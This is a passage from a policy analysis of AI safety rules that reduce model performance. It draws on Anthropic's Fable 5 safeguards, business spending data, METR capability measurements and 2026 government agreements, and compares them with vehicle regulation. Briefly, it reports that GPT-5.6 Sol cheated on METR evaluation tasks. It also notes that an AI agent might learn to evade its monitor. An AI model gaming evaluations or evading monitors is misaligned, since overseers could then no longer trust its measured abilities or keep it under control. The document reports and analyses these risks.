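Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day and said flagged requests would now go openly to Opus 4.8. It explained, as reproduced in Willison (2026), that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because users can probe it for weaknesses. A hidden one could be narrower and catch fewer harmless requests. Making the limits visible therefore probably meant more people ran into them, at least at first.

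### What customers did

Fable 5 was on sale for three days before Anthropic withdrew it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. The model returned on 1 July with a new classifier that flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

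The best spending data come from Ramp, a company that handles payments for American businesses. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that in the month after Fable 5 returned, it accounted for 6 percent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4 percent of their spending on Anthropic's models. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which AI companies measure use, so customers paid about twice as much for the same amount of use with Fable 5 as with Anthropic's other models. OpenAI's leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for 25 percent of the tokens businesses bought from OpenAI.

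Ramp blames the price and does not mention the safeguards. Using the same data, Nusca (2026) reported in late August that Fable 5's share had stalled at about 11 percent (*Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point?*). By then Anthropic was selling Claude Opus 5, which came close to Fable 5 at half the price.

Fable 5 did better in data from Vercel, which runs a service that software developers use to send requests to many AI models. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) puts Fable 5 at 13.2 percent of all July spending on the service, second to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's models together accounted for 65.1 percent, so Fable 5 made up about a fifth of the spending on Anthropic's models, almost twice its share in Ramp's data. Vercel's customers build software, so they may have had more use for the strongest coding model.

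After the suspension, Fable 5's daily volume on Vercel returned almost exactly to its earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July were new. Most of the first users may have stopped using it, though many had probably only been trying it out during those three days. Vercel's customers can switch models by changing one line of code, so they had little reason to keep using a model that didn't suit them.

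There is little sign of customers leaving Anthropic altogether. The share of American businesses paying for its products rose by 1.1 percentage points in July, to 43.5 percent, while OpenAI's rose by 0.2 points, to 39.7 percent. These figures are weak evidence about the safeguards, because a business that disliked Fable 5 could use another Anthropic model.

Customers who wanted fewer restrictions could also turn to openly released models, whose safeguards users can remove. These models' share of Vercel's token volume grew from 29 percent in June to 36 percent in July. Vercel attributes the growth mainly to price, and Ramp found that businesses buying AI for the first time still chose the large American companies. Neither Vercel nor Ramp asked customers whether they were trying to avoid refusals.

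The data therefore can't separate the effect of the safeguards from the effect of the price. Separating them would require comparing similar customers who paid the same price but got different numbers of refusals. Anthropic may have the records to do this, since it changed its classifiers several times while the price stayed the same, but it has not published such a comparison.

### How Anthropic loosened the safeguards

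Opus 5, released in July, avoided several things customers disliked about Fable 5. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, it sent fewer cybersecurity requests to an older model and answered questions about biology and chemistry itself, because Anthropic judged it less dangerous in those fields. It also had no 30-day retention rule. It scored 61 on an index of economically useful tasks and cost an average of $2.03 per task, while Fable 5 scored 60 and cost $2.75. On a coding test the two scored 70 and 70.5 percent, but Fable 5 cost more than twice as much to run.

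Anthropic also deliberately kept cybersecurity tasks out of Opus 5's training. ITPro reported that the company had earlier experimented with reducing the hacking abilities of Opus 4.7. A model with weaker hacking skills needs less filtering, so ordinary programmers run into fewer refusals. But nobody outside the company can tell how much better Opus 5 would be at legitimate security work if it had been trained on those tasks.

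On 7 August Anthropic replaced Fable 5's biology classifier with a more precise one. In Anthropic's tests, the change reduced the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model, Opus 5, by about 85 percent. People could now ask Fable 5 to explain symptoms or laboratory results, and clinicians could use it for more of their work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

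Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) repeats the 85 percent figure for biology, which probably refers to the August change, and adds that some users would see roughly 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 With Lower Costs and Fewer False Positives* (2026) says these users are those of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic also offered businesses privacy protections that it described as equivalent to keeping no data.

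Axios treats these changes as an effort to keep customers. It quotes only one person on the subject, Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models. He said the interventions were part of why his users wanted to rely less on Claude. His account is anecdotal, and his business benefits when customers use several models. Anthropic had said in June, before any of the spending data existed, that it meant to reduce false alarms over time.

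Anthropic says in its support pages that Opus 5 and its successor Opus 5.5 still block a narrow set of higher-risk requests or pass them to a less capable model. Anthropic now also considers how much it trusts the account making the request, so two customers who ask the same question may get different treatment.

Early data from after these changes show no obvious rush back to the strongest models. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* found that the most advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI made up 45 percent of the tokens businesses used, down from a peak of 53 percent in August. Some businesses told Ramp they had set a cheaper model as the default for all their staff. Ramp's figure combines Fable with Opus and Sol, so it could hide an increase in Fable's use. But many of these businesses were choosing less capable models to save money, though no safety rule required them to.

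## How far the vehicle cases apply to AI

A business that switches to a cheaper AI model, much like a driver who switches to a smaller engine, gives up some ability but can still do most of its work. The vehicle rules left most buyers in the same position. A safety rule for AI might take away more ability than the vehicle rules did, and regulators might find it harder to enforce.

### A slower truck still arrives

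A truck with a speed limiter still delivers its load, usually a few minutes later, but an AI system that can't act on its own may not do the job at all. Someone who wants a large program rewritten overnight gets little from a system that suggests one change and then waits until morning for approval.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern distinguishes tools, which only answer questions, from agents, which act for themselves. Gwern expects agents to be faster and more intelligent, and argues that buyers will therefore prefer them.

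The argument about speed is simple arithmetic. Suppose a person takes up a share h of the time needed for each decision, and the AI's part becomes s times faster. Then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

The speed-up can't exceed 1 ÷ h, however large s becomes. Gwern's example is a high-speed trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay. With the overseer in place, the process can never run more than twice as fast as it does now. Removing the overseer today would double its speed, but once the program itself became ten times faster, removing the overseer would make the whole process 11 times as fast. So the penalty for keeping a person involved grows as AI improves. The loss from truck speed limiters grew much less, because trucks did not become ten times faster.

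The argument about intelligence is that a system learns more from the same effort if it can choose its own data, decide how long to think and run its own experiments. Gwern adds that an agent can always behave like a tool by taking no action, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool.

That reasoning doesn't show how much worse the tool would be. Gwern also accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, though the pressure to use them would remain. Hauliers also had reasons to want faster trucks, but Europe has kept its speed limiters for more than thirty years.

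Some researchers think a non-agentic system could recover part of the loss. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the paper that proposed Scientist AI, argues that dangerous agency requires intelligence, goals and the means to act, so designers could keep the intelligence and leave out the goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) considers the objection that rivals able to search databases and run code would outcompete such a system. It proposes surrounding a predictor, which only estimates what is true, with separate software that gathers information under rules people can audit. The software may look something up only if doing so makes the answer to the current question more accurate.

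This design could recover some of the advantage in learning. It is less useful to customers who want the AI to carry out the work, and the paper leaves the design of a full agent to later research.

A rule could also let AI agents take some actions independently. A trading firm can let a program buy and sell without approval for each trade while limiting how much it may spend. Regulators might require approval only where an agent's mistakes could do serious harm. Users would lose much less under such a rule than under a ban on agents.

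Developers might find a complete ban hard to obey even if they wanted to. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that engineers can't make an AI passive just by wanting to, because training on harder problems tends to make a system behave more like an agent.

Gwern's argument is strongest for long tasks and very fast decisions, and weaker for tasks like medical diagnosis, where a doctor and patient have to act on the answer anyway.

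### Value that depends on rivals

A trading program makes money by detecting a price before other programs do. A company's security software has to find a flaw before attackers do, and a laboratory may want a discovery mainly to patent it first. In contests like these, a firm whose system is slightly less capable can lose nearly all of the benefit.

A shared rule works best where an AI system's value depends on outperforming competitors. If every trading firm had to wait equally long for a person's approval, the same firms would tend to win, and the public would lose little from markets that reacted a moment later. A shared rule helps less in security, because criminals won't follow it. It also helps less in medical research, where the race between laboratories would stay fair but patients would wait longer for a drug.

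Governments can see AI this way too. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). If he is right, a limit would do little harm to the United States or China if both kept it, but could put the United States at a great disadvantage if China did not.

### When AI helps build the next AI

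A weak engine in a 1973 car did not slow the engineers designing the 1975 model. AI developers use their own models to write code and run experiments, so a developer that has to weaken its model may also improve it more slowly.

Suppose a rule puts one developer four months behind its rivals and makes its research 10 percent slower. The developer would fall another 1.2 months behind each year, so after three years the gap would be 7.6 months. The gap would widen faster if the rivals' better models kept speeding up their research. Kokotajlo gives an extreme example of this, in which a project loses everything by being 100 days late.

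How much a loss compounds depends on how much of the research AI can speed up. If researchers spend half their time on experiments that must wait for scarce computers, even an infinitely fast AI researcher would only double the pace. Developers who fall behind can also copy published methods and hire people from the leaders. Kokotajlo adds that the gains from cutting corners may be small, and would then matter only if competition were extremely intense.

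A regulator could avoid slowing research by exempting models that developers use only internally, but those may be the most capable ones. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR put the best public models at about 12 hours in early 2026 and judged that companies' internal models had probably reached at least 16.

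### Models that cross borders

A foreign carmaker that wanted to sell in the United States had to meet American limits, and officials could stop its cars at the port. But an AI model can run on computers abroad and be used by American customers over the internet. If its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards.

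Governments still have ways to enforce a rule, because the largest models need data centres and paying customers, and officials can act against either. In June 2026 American export controls led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 for everyone. The same controls would have had less effect on a developer with no staff, computers or assets under American control, though the government could still forbid American businesses to pay for its models.

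AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, which draws lessons from nuclear power and other technologies, suggests that the experience of regulating nuclear power is more relevant if powerful AI needs large facilities that inspectors can track than if people can build it from ordinary parts. Even with a large site, it can be hard to tell what it is doing, because a data centre training an AI may look like one updating a search engine.

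A rule would therefore probably work best on the newest and largest models. It would become less effective as computing became cheaper and published models caught up.

### Finding a replacement for the exhaust test

The EPA could compare a car's exhaust with a limit of 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile. Nobody has an equivalent unit for AI safety. For example, a bill in Congress would ban AI systems that can deceive people, but regulators would have to decide which tests to use and how much deception to allow.

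Even measuring ability can be difficult. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports that the model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures reliable. A law that banned models with a horizon above 100 hours would have allowed or banned this one depending on how officials treated the cheating.

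The exhaust test had flaws too, and regulators added road tests after diesel manufacturers cheated. AI regulators could likewise improve their tests over time. They could also require precautions that inspectors can check directly, such as a record of every action or a person's approval for large payments. A system could meet these requirements and still be unsafe, just as a truck can have a full tank of exhaust fluid and still pollute.

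A more serious difference is how much harm one violation can do. AI Impacts points out that the risks of past technologies mostly grew with the number of units built, while a single powerful AI might endanger the whole world. An emissions rule could clean the air if 90 percent of cars obeyed it, but that level of compliance might not be enough for the most dangerous AI systems. It could still greatly reduce everyday harms such as fraud or faulty code.

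### Looking for AI's catalytic converter

The catalytic converter cleaned the exhaust instead of weakening the engine. The closest equivalent for AI would be a monitor that blocks dangerous actions or answers while leaving the model's abilities intact. Anthropic's more precise biology classifier was a small step in this direction.

Catalytic converters worked only because refiners supplied unleaded gasoline. Similarly, an AI monitor may work only if the model's reasoning stays readable, and keeping it readable may reduce the model's performance. Unlike exhaust gas, an AI agent may also learn to evade the system meant to control it.

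Developers may not produce such a solution without outside support. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago compares the problem to that of renewable energy, which governments and investors supported before it could compete with fossil fuels. Drago wants similar backing for AI that helps people work instead of replacing them, and thinks it has to come while workers can still afford such tools. Otherwise the tools might end up like nuclear power, feasible but too expensive.

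Rules can also stop engineers from learning. According to AI Impacts, nuclear plants at first became cheaper by a constant fraction each time total capacity doubled. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, so builders had fewer chances to learn how to make them cheap and safe. American carmakers, by contrast, kept selling millions of cars under the emissions standards and improved their designs.

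This suggests that AI developers are more likely to recover lost performance if a rule lets them keep selling restricted models. But they might also learn how to build more dangerous models. AI Impacts is very uncertain how much restricting deployment would slow that learning.

### A rule that costs ten percentage points

A rule that makes AI agents ask permission before certain steps might reduce the share of tasks they complete unaided from, say, 80 to 70 percent. A customer with 100 tasks would then have to help with 30 of them instead of 20, or 50 percent more. If a project needed five such tasks in a row, and they failed independently, the chance of finishing it without help would fall from 33 to 17 percent.

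METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of tasks near the limit of its ability and always failed on another third. A second attempt at each failed task would help only with the rest, so it would raise the success rate from 70 percent to less than the 91 percent expected if failures were random. It wouldn't help at all where the agent had stopped because it needed permission.

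METR's data also make it possible to express the loss as months of progress. METR fits a curve that can be written as

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = k × ln(H ÷ t)

where p is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a skilled person, H is the model's time horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Metavert gives GPT-5.4 a horizon of 5.7 hours and an 80 percent success rate on tasks of 54 minutes. These figures make k about 0.75.

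If success on the 54-minute tasks falls to 70 percent, the left side falls from ln 4 to ln(7 ÷ 3), a drop of 0.54. Dividing by 0.75 gives a drop of 0.72 in ln H, which cuts the horizon roughly in half, to 2.8 hours. METR (2026) estimates that horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, so the rule would set progress back by about four and a half months. The same calculation for the six recent models in Metavert's data gives delays of 107 to 171 days. These figures are rough because the horizons have wide margins of error and the data leave out the newest models.

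The effect on competition depends on who has to follow the rule. The table is based on an assumed delay of four months for developers that follow it. It also uses invented leads for the leading developer of two months over a domestic rival, six months over a foreign rival, and nine months over a small developer abroad that never follows the rule.

| Who follows the rule | Lead over domestic rival | Lead over foreign rival | Lead over small developer |
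|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| The leading developer alone | 2 months behind | 2 months | 5 months |
| All developers in its country | 2 months | 2 months | 5 months |
| All major developers | 2 months | 6 months | 5 months |

A developer that adopted the rule alone would lose first place in its home country. It might keep some customers by cutting its price, since many businesses already choose weaker models to save money, but it would still have a strong reason to drop the rule.

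A national rule would keep domestic developers level with one another. The country would still be ahead at first, but if the rule also slowed its research by 10 percent, the foreign rival would catch up in about 20 months. The government could apply the rule to foreign developers' local sales. That would protect its own developers at home, but local businesses would compete against companies abroad that used better agents.

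If all the major developers followed the rule, none would fall behind the others because of it. But their customers would still have to rescue 30 tasks instead of 20, and the small developer would be four months closer to taking those customers.

All this assumes the rule affects every kind of work about equally. If the lost ten points were all in one field, most customers wouldn't notice, but a few would find the product useless, much as biologists did with Fable 5.

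### Technologies that people held back

Some writers think societies could restrain AI much more than this. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argued that people who fear a dangerous AI should at least consider stopping anyone from building it, instead of only racing to build a safe one first. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) says that people have delayed or abandoned a surprising number of promising technologies that many at the time thought inevitable.

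AI Impacts describes three high-stakes cases. Geoengineering to cool the planet might bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a thousandth of the cost, yet scientists and activists have prevented most of the research. Safety oversight made American nuclear plants about ten times as expensive to build, and Italy banned nuclear power. Researchers did not deliberately infect volunteers to test covid vaccines until several vaccines had been approved, although doing so earlier might have made vaccines available more than a month sooner.

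These cases show that a large benefit to society doesn't guarantee that anyone will pursue a technology. But AI Impacts doubts how strongly companies were tempted to pursue these technologies, because much of the benefit would have gone to the public rather than to whoever paid for the work. AI companies can charge their users directly. A commenter on the forum post *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* makes a similar objection to comparing AI with nuclear power. The commenter argues that politicians will find it harder to win support for strict rules on AI because a company can train and sell a system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later.

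Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, offers another reason for doubt, which Drago quotes. It argues that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas did nearly the same job, while nuclear weapons spread because nothing else could replace them. Drago replies that this theory is impossible to disprove, because Mechanize can claim that any technology people held back was never decisive.

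Still, Mechanize's distinction is useful for judging performance-reducing rules. A car with a weak engine was a close substitute for one with a strong engine. By Mechanize's reasoning, a restriction on AI could last if restricted AI can do nearly the same work as unrestricted AI; otherwise, nuclear weapons may be the better comparison.

Critics of slowing down also warn that computing power would keep growing during a pause, so AI might advance suddenly afterwards. A rule that only made products less capable would carry less of this risk, because development would continue.

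### What companies and governments have agreed

In late September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it, nor did any Chinese company.

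The accord had no deadlines until December. Stan (2026) lists the new ones in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to form a safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review its compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

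None of this directly requires a company to sell a less capable model, so the accord is closer to an equipment rule. The controls could still reduce performance. The White House said the controls should keep models from accessing technical systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An agent that had to ask before using an unfamiliar system would complete fewer tasks unaided. But each company sets its own standards, so a company that feared falling behind could choose weak ones. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House is considering whether to make the accord binding.

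The United States and China have agreed on less. At a September summit in Washington, they decided to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs. At their November meeting in Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

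Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This comes closest to a shared rule that reduces performance, because waiting for a person slows a military response. But it would be hard to verify, since an outside observer can't tell from a missile strike whether a person approved it, whereas inspectors can test a car's exhaust.

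Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. On 23 September they announced a bill that would ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then need the department's approval before releasing a system to the public. AI Impacts observes that regulators get blamed when something they approved goes wrong and get little credit when it goes well, so the department might tend to refuse approval.

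*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, works more like a speed limiter than an emissions standard because it caps ability directly. It defines superintelligence to include systems that merely match people across a broad range of tasks, so whether the ban covers models already on sale could depend on how regulators interpret "broad."

Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the tech industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such agreements and to use export controls. But negotiations could take years, and in the meantime the pause would apply only to developers subject to American law.

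Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have called for more government oversight, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that tech executives urged the United Nations to act. But asking for oversight is much easier than accepting a weaker product. Cappelletti gave Sanders's bill long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress. If it doesn't pass before that Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.
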